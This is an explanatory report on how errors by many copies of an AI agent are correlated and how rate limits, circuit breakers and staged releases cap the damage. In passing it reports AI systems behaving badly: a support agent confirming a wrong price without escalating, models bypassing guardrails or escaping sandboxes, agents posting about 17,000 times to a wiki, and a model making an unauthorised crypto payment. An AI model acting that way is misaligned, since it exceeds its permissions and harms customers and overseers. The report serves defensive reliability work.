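# Reviewing incidents when AI agents repeat the same failure thousands of times

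## Why reviewing errors one at a time fails when an agent repeats them

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, not only by producing text. For example, a shop might use one to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the request against the shop's written policy, and then either pays the refund or refuses it. One run of an agent on one task is an invocation. An invocation can contain many actions, which are steps that have an effect outside the model, such as a payment, a deletion or a message sent. A tool call that only looks something up is not an action, because it changes nothing outside the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, makes a similar distinction, with one kind of record for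 the invocation of an agent and another for each use of a tool.

An agent's mistakes are harder to undo than a chatbot's because the agent has access to tools. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, classifies financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. A refund agent makes payments and sends messages all day.

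A company can also run thousands of copies of an agent in parallel that share the same model, instructions and documents. If one of these has a fault, the fault affects every copy that uses it and is the shared cause of the errors that follow. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each invocation failed independently, and researchers can measure the strength of the correlation in several ways.

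In July 2026, the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer to say that a $66 subscription for 48 rolls would become $69.50 for 24 rolls. The 24 was a typo for 48. When the customer asked about it, the company's AI support agent confirmed the wrong price and did not pass the question to a person, and the company then suspended the agent (Mitchell, 2026, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*). Mitchell describes only one customer, but emails about price changes usually go to many subscribers, and any other copy of the agent that was asked the same question could have given the same answer.

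### Case review and what it takes for granted

Most organisations that deal with the public correct their errors one case at a time. When a report or complaint arrives, a reviewer gathers the evidence and decides whether something went wrong. If it did, the organisation offers a remedy, usually to the person who complained.

In some industries these steps are law. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets them out for financial firms in its *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules*. A firm that receives a complaint must investigate it competently and impartially, assess whether to uphold it and what redress is appropriate, explain the decision to the complainant, and promptly honour any offer the complainant accepts. American banks follow a comparable routine for errors in electronic payments. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund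 Transfer Act and Regulation E*, a guide for bank compliance staff, explains that the bank's duties begin when it receives a notice from the customer that meets three requirements. The notice must reach the bank within 60 days of the statement that first shows the error, identify the customer and the account, and indicate why the customer believes there is an error, with the type, date and amount where possible. The bank then has 10 business days, or 45 calendar days where the longer limit applies, to reach a decision and correct any error it finds.

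Reviewing errors one at a time has clear benefits, because someone with authority reads the facts of the particular case and the complainant gets a reasoned answer. But it depends on errors arriving slowly, being mostly unrelated to one another, and being noticed by the person harmed. Nobody had to write these assumptions down while the errors came from human clerks, who work at a limited pace and tend to make different mistakes.

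In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were already investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails or escaping a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Many of the incidents arose in internal testing, some of it designed to provoke misbehaviour. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. The figure comes from unnamed sources, who said the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad runs comes to tens of thousands.

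Far fewer incidents have been described publicly in writing. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page described 19 in mid-October. That number is not directly comparable with the larger one, which covers two companies and is based on a much looser definition of an incident. Any count also depends on what is treated as a single incident. OpenAI refers to the "wiki incident" as one incident, but *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A team that opened a file for each post would have had about 17,000 files on the same episode.

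Reviewing errors one at a time leads reviewers to assume that the errors are unrelated. Under the FCA's rule, reviewers always decide complaints individually, and similarity to other complaints appears only in a list of factors that "may be relevant" to assessing each one. A reviewer can follow the rule fully in a thousand files and settle each one correctly without fixing the problem that caused the complaints.

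Something close to this happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved automation but no AI agents. The government averaged annual income figures from the tax office into fortnightly earnings and automatically sent debt notices to welfare recipients on that basis. People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won, and the averaging was the shared cause of the errors. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the minister cited a later royal commission's finding that the tribunal had held the use of averaging to be wrong in at least 424 cases. The department neither appealed these rulings nor changed its method. The commission wrote that it "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" (quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*). According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme was under heavy public criticism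 by the end of 2016 but ran until November 2019, and the government did not decide until 2020 to reduce every debt raised through averaging to zero.

It is debatable how much of this was a problem of volume. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year, which does not sound impossible, even with the branch's other work. Unwillingness probably mattered more. Still, correcting 424 cases did not lead to the method being corrected, because no step in case-by-case review required anyone to trace the errors back to it.

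Reviewing errors one at a time can also depend on customers to report them. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on payment rules, *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, the error procedures apply when the consumer gives notice, but not when the bank itself discovers and corrects an error. This makes sense for a missing deposit, which the account holder is well placed to spot, but less sense for a refund agent's errors. A customer who receives money the shop did not owe has no reason to report it, and a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may well assume the refusal is correct.

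Complaints did not alert OpenAI promptly to its own agents' behaviour either. In one case that Forlini describes, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and made an unauthorised payment from it on 26 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in September. Most of the 19 incidents date from May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later.

### The exposure formula

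Exposure is the number of wrong actions that agents take before someone or something stops them. A simple formula gives it:

**wrong actions = actions per hour × share that are wrong × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to stop)**

Suppose a refund agent makes 10,000 decisions an hour across all its copies, and 0.5% of them, or 50 an hour, are normally wrong. Then someone uploads a policy document with a mistake in the rules on who is entitled to a refund. The agent starts refusing some customers it should pay and paying some it should refuse, and its error rate rises to 5%, or 500 wrong decisions an hour. If the agent stops eight hours after the upload, it has made 4,000 wrong decisions. Of those, 400 would have been expected without the faulty document, so the document probably caused the other 3,600.

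Suppose the shop has a review team that reads six files an hour. In those eight hours it gets through 48 files, or 0.06% of the decisions. Reading only the 4,000 wrong decisions would take about 667 hours, or 83 eight-hour days, but nobody can pick them out at the start because they are scattered among 76,000 right ones. Reading all 80,000 would take more than six years.

The team seemed adequate before the fault only because most wrong decisions never reached it. It could review six files an hour, so it could keep up with 50 wrong decisions an hour as long as no more than 12% of the people affected complained. If 12% still complain after the upload, and do so immediately, 60 complaints arrive each hour. After eight hours, the team has 432 unread files, which is 72 hours of work. Real complaints would arrive over days or weeks, which would spread the load but give the shop less warning while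 the agent is still running.

Reviewing the 48 files well doesn't help much either. The reviewer sees that a customer should have had a refund, pays it and closes the file. But the policy document stays in place, and the agent makes another 500 wrong decisions in the next hour. More reviewers would shorten the queue, but the shop would need 83 teams of this size just to read the wrong decisions as fast as the agent makes them.

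The formula has a precedent in site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022) describes how engineers at Google rank the risks to a service by estimating the time to detect a failure, the time to repair it, the time between failures and the share of users affected. A table in conference slides from USENIX (2018) applies these estimates to several risks. In one row, an operator accidentally deletes a database. All users lose service, detection takes 5 minutes and repair takes 480, and it happens once in 1,460 days, which comes to 121 "bad minutes" a year. In another row, a bug in a new release breaks an uncommon type of request for 2% of users every 90 days. Repair takes only 30 minutes, but detection takes 1,440, which brings the total to about 119 bad minutes a year. The minor bug therefore causes nearly as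 many bad minutes as the loss of the whole database, and almost all of them come from the day it goes undetected.

This method needs two changes for agents. The formula counts actions instead of minutes, because an outage ends when the service works again, but a wrong refund is still wrong after the agent has stopped. It also splits the time to repair into time to decide and time to stop, because different controls shorten each. Deciding can take a long time. Hochstein (2026), a writer on software reliability, predicts in the post *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents will first try to fix some problems themselves and make them worse, so that people arrive late and have to make sense of the software and the agents together. The prediction is about agents that do operations work, and Hochstein does not give a case of it. But someone who finds strange refunds at hour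 six would also have to work out whether the cause is the model, the policy document, a broken tool or a run of unusual customers before feeling safe to switch anything off.

### Which controls act on which term

The first of the three time terms, detection latency, is the time from the first wrong action until someone or something recognises the failure. Reliability engineers use a close equivalent, time to detect, which O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* measures from the start of the impact until an operator can see the incident. Small technical delays count towards it. In Sachto's example, a log system that needs five minutes to take in data adds five minutes to every alert. For the refund agent, those five minutes mean about 42 more wrong decisions.

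A rate limit caps how many actions of a given kind an agent may take in a given time. A cap of 5,000 refund decisions an hour would have halved the exposure, to 2,000, even if nobody had noticed the fault sooner. It would also have made customers wait on ordinary days.

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically suspends activity when a measured signal crosses a threshold. It shortens the time needed to decide, because the shop has made the decision in advance, and it removes most of the delay in stopping. Some delay remains because, as Sachto points out, even automated measures need time to take effect. The breaker also needs a signal that changes when the agent makes errors. When it trips, it suspends correct work too, and even with the faulty document in place, 9,500 of the agent's 10,000 decisions each hour are right.

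Rollback means returning a system or its data to an earlier state. Here it could just mean restoring the previous policy document, which stops the repeated error sooner because nobody has to write and test a corrected version first. Someone does have to suspect the document before they can do this. The agent can then keep working at its old error rate of 50 wrong decisions an hour, but restoring the document doesn't recover the refunds it has already paid.

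The share of wrong decisions is the hardest term to know in advance, and the 5% in this example is an assumption. In a real failure, the share would depend on how many copies of the agent and how many kinds of request the fault affects at once.

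## How far copies of an agent fail together

The faulty policy document in the refund example raised the error rate to 5% because every copy of the agent read it. Copies can also fail together for other reasons. A bad day can bring 20 wrong actions or 10,000, depending on how strongly the copies' errors are correlated.

### Shared causes, spread and unusual inputs

A shared cause can lie in the model's weights, the prompt, a tool or a data source. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and attributed 28.0% to data in a format the software didn't expect, and 21.9% to changes in outside software that the agent relied on. Every copy running the same code would be exposed to such a fault. The study counted faults rather than wrong actions, so it doesn't show which kind of fault does the most damage.

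A failure can also spread from one agent to another. A refund agent might wrongly mark a customer as a suspected fraudster, and every agent that later opened the customer's record would refuse to pay. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment of 29,000 runs in which researchers inserted faults into the messages between agents. Agents arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed only about 3% of their tasks, while those in a flat arrangement completed 53% because the correct information could still reach them by another path. About 21% of the failures produced no immediate sign of a problem.

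Finally, many agents can receive the same unusual input. Suppose a strike leaves thousands of parcels in a courier's depot, and the tracking page lists them as "delivered to depot". Thousands of customers ask for refunds, and the copies of the agent refuse because they read the page as proof of delivery. Nobody has changed the agent, and no copy has passed anything to another. Restoring an earlier policy document would not help these customers or remove a false fraud marker.

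*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of a common input, using questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. When copies of one model answered the same question, their errors varied independently around the model's average error on that question, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. Different models had similar average errors on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.83 across 105 pairs of models, or about 0.65 using methods that give less weight to extreme values. A question that misleads one copy is therefore likely to mislead most other copies of the same model, and often other models as well.

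### Why the average error rate misleads

Suppose a group of agents takes a batch of 10,000 actions, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the number of wrong actions has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3. Fewer than one batch in 500 would contain more than 20 errors.

Now suppose the only possible fault makes all 10,000 actions in a batch fail together, and each batch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having it. The mean is still 10 errors per batch, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 316. On average, 999 of every 1,000 batches contain no errors and one contains 10,000. A team that tested 100 batches would have about a 90% chance of seeing no errors.

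Most real systems fall somewhere between these cases. The usual measure is the correlation ρ between the errors of two actions, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) defines for agents with the same error rate p:

**ρ = (probability that both are wrong − p²) / (p × (1 − p))**

It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two actions are always right or wrong together. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one village, whose answers tend to be alike. They correct for it with the design effect, a term that Kish coined in 1965 for the ratio of an estimate's variance under a complex sample design to its variance under a simple random sample of the same size, as the UN Statistics Division explains. For groups of m actions, the formula is:

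**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

If 10,000 actions fall into groups of 1,000 and ρ is 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1, or 100.9. The actions then give as much information about the error rate as 10,000 / 100.9, or about 99, independent actions. The standard deviation in the example rises from about 3 to about 32. Even a ρ of 0.001, too small to notice by looking at pairs of actions, doubles the variance in groups this large.

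Lynn and Gabler warn that the formula can be a poor approximation when group sizes vary, as they would if a shop grouped its actions by hour and had far more customers in the evening. The design effect is also specific to each estimate, so a shop would need separate figures for wrong refunds and wrong messages.

Pairwise correlation also can't determine how often all the models fail at once, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. Two different patterns of failure fit that description. In the first, either all three are wrong or exactly one is, with the four possible outcomes equally likely, so all three fail together on a quarter of tasks. In the second, either none is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally likely outcomes, so all three never fail together.

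### The beta-factor model and how to estimate it from logs

Reliability engineers have long dealt with machines that fail together. A power plant may have several backup pumps, but one flood can disable them all. The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and that the rest occur independently.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the model to three agents that answer the same request and vote. If each is wrong one time in 1,000 and the errors are independent, at least two are wrong about three times in a million. With a β of 0.1, shared failures make all three wrong about 100 times in a million. Voting still reduces errors tenfold, but adding more agents can't bring the rate below 100 in a million.

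Even a small correlation between agents' errors can keep a majority vote from meeting a strict reliability target. *The Six Sigma Agent* gives a formula for the failure rate in which the shared part is ρ × p, where ρ is the correlation and p is each agent's error rate. If 11 voting agents are each wrong 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.01 makes that part alone 500 errors per million, far above the paper's target of 3.4. The paper contradicts this formula when it states that the same agents can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the target.

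The beta-factor model's assumption that a shared failure hits everything is too strong for most agent faults. The refund agent's error rate rose to 5%, not 100%, because the document was wrong about only some requests. A shop could make the assumption fit better by applying the model to one kind of request at a time.

β also depends on the period it covers. In the eight hours of the refund failure, the document caused 3,600 of the 4,000 errors, so β was 0.9. If such a failure happens once a year and the agent otherwise makes 50 errors an hour, 24 hours a day, β for the whole year is below 0.01. The yearly figure makes shared causes look negligible, so the shop should also record how often they occur and how many actions each one affects.

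To estimate these quantities, the shop needs a log of which versions of the model, prompt, documents and tools produced each action, and people to mark a random sample of actions right or wrong. It can then group the sampled actions by what they have in common, such as the prompt version or the hour. Suppose 5% of the sampled actions are wrong. If errors were independent, both actions would be wrong in 0.25% of pairs from the same group. If both are wrong in 0.725% of pairs, ρ is (0.00725 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or 0.1. To estimate β, reviewers trace each error in the sample to its cause and calculate the share that came from a common cause.

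Replaying requests helps to tell the routes apart. If 18 of 20 fresh copies get the same request wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shop can run the request again with last week's prompt or document and see whether the errors disappear. It can also run the request without the notes left by other agents, to check whether the failure spread from one of them.

Logs are least useful for the rarest and largest failures. If the risk is constant, then after 90 days without a shared fault the shop can be 95% confident only that the daily chance of one is below about 3.3%, so shared faults could still average about one a month.

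### Evidence from separate programs and models

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and the programs vote on the output, in the hope that people working independently will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, each of which had to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million random test cases.

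Each of the 27 programs succeeded on more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times if their failures were independent, but this happened 1,255 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. Some students had misunderstood the same mathematics. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. The experiment covered one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than it would be if programs failed independently, but they did not conclude that it never works.

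Language models from different companies also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of 12,032 questions, answered by 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

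Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent rankings, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

More capable models tend to make more similar errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, since two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, which matters when AI reviewers share the agents' errors.

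Both studies used multiple-choice tests. Chen tested 67 newer models from 21 providers on mathematics problems that required a written answer. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. A wrong answer key could also make every model appear to fail, but in the study of numerical estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

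In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A shop can't take its own ρ from any of these experiments, because they all measure answers, and the correlation between actions also depends on the shop's tools, documents and customers.

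### Teams in which no agent takes responsibility

Agents that divide one job between them can also fail together by omission. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to prioritize either safety or cost.

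With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from the team's results on one task.

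Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker for news recommendations. Another AI model labelled the behaviours and had to support each label with a quotation. It had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced the labels.

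Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety specification. This result applies more to agents that share a job than to refund agents that each handle a different customer.

### Whether different models or prompts reduce the correlation

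Switching providers helps only a little. On a mix of easier tests, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Using different models helps more when one model has a fault the others don't, such as a bad update.

The benefit depends on how a company uses the models. Suppose the shop splits its 10,000 actions evenly between two models, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting all its actions wrong. The shop still expects 10 errors on average. Each model's failure affects 5,000 actions instead of 10,000, but failures happen about twice as often, and the standard deviation falls from 316 to 224.

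Having several models answer every request and vote could reduce the expected number of errors, but the shop pays for every answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, and that language models have made it much cheaper. An agent's running costs, however, recur with every request. The extra models may also be worse. Chen found that a group of different models beat repeated answers from one model when the models were equally good, but rarely beat the best single model unless something in the request indicated which model to trust.

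Giving copies of an agent different prompts removes one possible source of correlated errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) repeatedly ran small models on sets of test questions. Ali found no sign that errors on different questions occurred together in 12 sets of runs that used a separate random seed for each answer. Errors did cluster in both sets of runs where all the questions in a run shared the same worked examples in the prompt. Ali's test could miss small clusters, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the models that companies now use as agents.

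Giving copies of an agent new roles or reworded prompts is not enough to keep them from failing together if they still work from the same premise. Drawing on their experience with coding agents at a design software company, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Loop Engineering* that a "reviewer" with the same context as the agent that did the work may simply restate its conclusion. Extra prompts also add work, since the shop has to test each one and update all of them whenever its refund policy changes.

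None of this would have helped with the faulty refund document. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that varied agents still fail together when they all read the same faulty evidence. Two different models with different prompts would both have applied the wrong rule. To catch the mistake, the shop would need a check that uses another source, such as a sample of past refunds that staff had already decided correctly. That takes staff time, and someone has to update the sample when the policy itself changes.

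## Capping how much an agent can do before a check

An organization can't know in advance how badly its agents will fail together, but it can decide how much they may do before someone checks the results. A rate limit sets that cap during normal operation. When something changes, the organization can use a staged release, which applies the change to a small share of traffic first and expands it only after checks.

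### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Suppose the shop wants to limit large refunds, which it defines as those over $200. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The shop sets up a counter, the "bucket", which holds at most b tokens and starts full.
2. Software adds r tokens an hour and discards any that don't fit.
3. Before the payment system pays a large refund, it removes one token.
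4. If the bucket is empty, the refund waits for a new token.

At the start of any period the bucket holds at most b tokens, and over the next t hours it gains at most rt more. Each refund uses one, so:

**large refunds in t hours ≤ b + rt**

With a burst size b of 200 and a refill rate r of 100 an hour, at most 1,000 large refunds (200 + 100 × 8) can go out in eight hours. If 5% of them are wrong, as in the faulty document example, that is about 50 wrong refunds.

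The limit holds for any eight-hour period, whenever it begins. A simpler counter that allows 300 refunds an hour and resets on the hour would let 300 through at 9:59 and another 300 at 10:00. The token bucket would let through about 203 in those two minutes.

The 50 is a maximum, and the cap may not be what limits the number of wrong refunds. If the shop normally pays 80 large refunds an hour, a fault that makes 5% of them wrong produces 32 wrong refunds in eight hours, and the bucket never empties. A cap set above normal traffic only restricts faults that increase the number of actions. Suppose customers ask for 400 large refunds an hour, the agent normally pays 80, and a fault makes it pay them all. Without a cap, it would pay 3,200 in eight hours, and 2,560 of those would be wrong. With the cap, the bucket is empty after 40 minutes, and the agent pays 1,000 over the eight hours, about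 800 of them wrongly.

### What to count

A cap on the number of refunds counts a $250 refund the same as a $5,000 one, but a thousand refunds would cost the shop $250,000 at the smaller size and $5 million at the larger. The shop can limit the cost by making each token worth a dollar, so that a $5,000 refund uses 5,000 tokens. Stockbrokers apply similar limits to orders before sending them to an exchange.

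A cap on payments doesn't catch mistakes that cost the shop nothing. The faulty policy document led the agent to refuse customers who were owed a refund, and no limit on payments would have slowed those refusals. The shop could cap refusals too, but it would then have to decide what happens to a customer whose refusal is on hold.

Counting the people affected matters most when one action reaches many of them. An agent that emails 20,000 customers through a mailing tool may have taken only one action. A token bucket that uses one token per recipient would stop the email, or at least hold it until someone read it.

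The shop can also set tight caps on irreversible actions, such as payments and sent messages, and loose ones on the rest, such as draft replies and internal notes. Whether an action is reversible can depend on time, though. Staff can restore a deleted record only while a backup exists, and a late refund helps a customer less if they have already borrowed money to replace the goods.

A shop can combine these caps by requiring each action to take tokens from every bucket that applies to it. More buckets will hold up valid refunds more often, so the shop would probably start with caps on money and irreversible actions.

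### One agent, one customer or the whole fleet

Suppose the shop runs 2,000 copies of the agent, and each may pay at most two large refunds an hour. Together, the copies could pay 4,000 an hour. In the fault where the agents pay all 400 requests, each copy pays an average of one large refund every five hours, far below its limit. The combined maximum can also grow without anyone changing the limit, because many systems start more copies when traffic rises.

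The copies need to draw on one bucket shared across the whole fleet, because shrinking the individual limits would delay valid refunds. Dividing 100 refunds an hour equally among 2,000 copies gives each copy one refund every 20 hours, so a copy that received two valid requests in a morning would have to hold one.

A cap per agent still helps with a single copy stuck in a loop. A cap per customer prevents several copies from paying the same person five times, and it limits what one fraudster can gain by trying many copies. But it doesn't stop a fault that pays 3,000 different customers once each.

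With the fleet-wide cap, a fault in one kind of request can use up all the tokens and leave none for customers with valid claims of another kind. Every payment also depends on the shared counter, so the shop has to decide whether payments stop or continue when the counter is down. The counter belongs in the payment system, because an agent with a faulty prompt may not follow a limit written into that prompt.

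Retries make the total harder to control. Suppose the payment system fails and each of the 2,000 copies tries again every ten seconds. Together they send 200 requests a second, about 70 times the normal load, which may keep the payment system from recovering. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, warns against retrying at fixed intervals for this reason. It recommends exponential backoff, in which the wait grows after each failed attempt, for example from one second to two and then four. It also recommends jitter, a random variation in the wait that keeps the copies from all retrying at once, and a retry budget, which limits the number of retries. Agents should retry only errors that are likely to be temporary.

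A retry can also pay a customer twice if the first payment went through but its confirmation was lost. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference and having the payment system ignore repeats. The shop should also deduct a token for every attempt, since the payment may have gone through even if the attempt seems to have failed.

### Staged release

Suppose the shop had given the faulty new policy document to only 1% of its traffic. The agent would have made 100 decisions an hour under that document and got about five wrong, instead of 500. After eight hours, the document would have produced 40 wrong decisions rather than 4,000. The other 99% of traffic would have continued at the old error rate.

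The drawback is that five errors an hour provide little evidence. Under the old document, 100 decisions an hour would produce one error every two hours on average. If the shop checked all 100 and withdrew the change after finding three or more errors in an hour, then in the first hour it would catch this fault about 88% of the time and wrongly withdraw a harmless change about 1.4% of the time.

Smaller faults take much longer to find. If the new document only doubled the error rate, to 1%, the shop would expect 16 errors in 16 hours instead of 8. A rule that withdrew the change at 13 or more errors would catch the fault about 81% of the time, but it would also withdraw a harmless change about 6% of the time.

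Both calculations assume that someone checks every decision. The review team reads six files an hour, so in an eight-hour day it would read 48 of the 800 decisions made under the faulty document. It would expect to find two or three errors, with about a 9% chance of finding none. The speed of review limits what this shop learns more than the size of the release does.

A small release helps most when checking is slow. The agent has to make three errors before reviewers can find three, whatever share of traffic it handles. That takes about 36 minutes at 1% and about 22 seconds at 100%. But if check results arrive four hours later, the agent will have made another 20 errors at 1% and another 2,000 at 100%.

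Companies widen their releases at different speeds. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Vercel, a web hosting company, releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Amazon begins with one machine, then a small region, and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. On Vercel's schedule, the faulty refund document would cause 150 wrong decisions in the first stage, and 2,700 before it reached everyone if nobody noticed the problem.

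Automatic checks can make this faster. According to paddo, the payments company Stripe released changes to its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them because they failed checks. Stripe hasn't said how many of those were false alarms, so the figure doesn't show how accurate the checks were. Such checks may be harder to build for a refund agent, since the software that pays refunds can't easily distinguish a wrong one from a right one.

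### Faults that a small release misses

A fault that appears in one request in 10,000 will occur about once an hour across the full fleet. In a 1% release, it will occur about once in 100 hours, so there is only an 8% chance of seeing it in the first eight hours. The shop can partly make up for this by testing the new version on old requests chosen for being unusual, but those tests only cover problems somebody has thought to collect.

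Other faults take too long to show. A customer who was wrongly refused might complain two weeks later, after the release has reached everyone. paddo's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about the agent's quality to three changes, at least one of which had passed weeks of internal testing. The company promised gradual rollouts and longer observation periods for changes of this kind. A longer wait would help catch faults that customers are slow to report, but it would also delay every good change. For refunds, it would usually be quicker to have staff check a sample of decisions.

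Staged release also can't catch a change that bypasses it. In November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage of nearly six hours after a change to database permissions. As paddo recounts, the change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which made a data file too big for the software that read it. The software had a defect, but the permissions change that triggered it was made outside the usual release process.

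The refund shop has the same weakness if it rolls out new models and prompts in stages but lets staff upload policy documents directly to every copy. It could treat each document as a release, with a version number and a trial on 1% of traffic. This would be awkward when the policy really has changed, because for a few hours two customers with identical claims would get different answers.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

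The best-known failure of this kind came from the security company CrowdStrike. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers running its software a file describing new signs of an attack, and the computers that loaded the file crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That averages about 109,000 devices a minute.

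CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages. New versions went to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The file was configuration data, which CrowdStrike did not release in stages. If it had gone to 1% of the affected devices first, about 85,000 would have crashed, provided CrowdStrike noticed the crashes before widening the release.

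A rare input triggered the fault. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this type of file had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. In tests and in earlier files, the 21st field was set to match anything, so the program never had to look for the missing value. The company released four such files in March and April without trouble. The July file required a specific match in that field, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. Releasing the July file in stages would almost certainly have revealed the problem, because a crash is immediate and obvious, but staging the earlier files would not have, however slow the rollout.

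Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Getting about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations back online took until 29 July. The company has since added staged deployment for these files, with a waiting period at each stage, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

### The outages of November 2026

Staging takes time, which is a problem when a change is urgent. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, several American banks, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within about a week. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA blamed hurried patches. AI models had found security flaws, and organisations were rushing to patch them before attackers with similar tools could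 exploit them.

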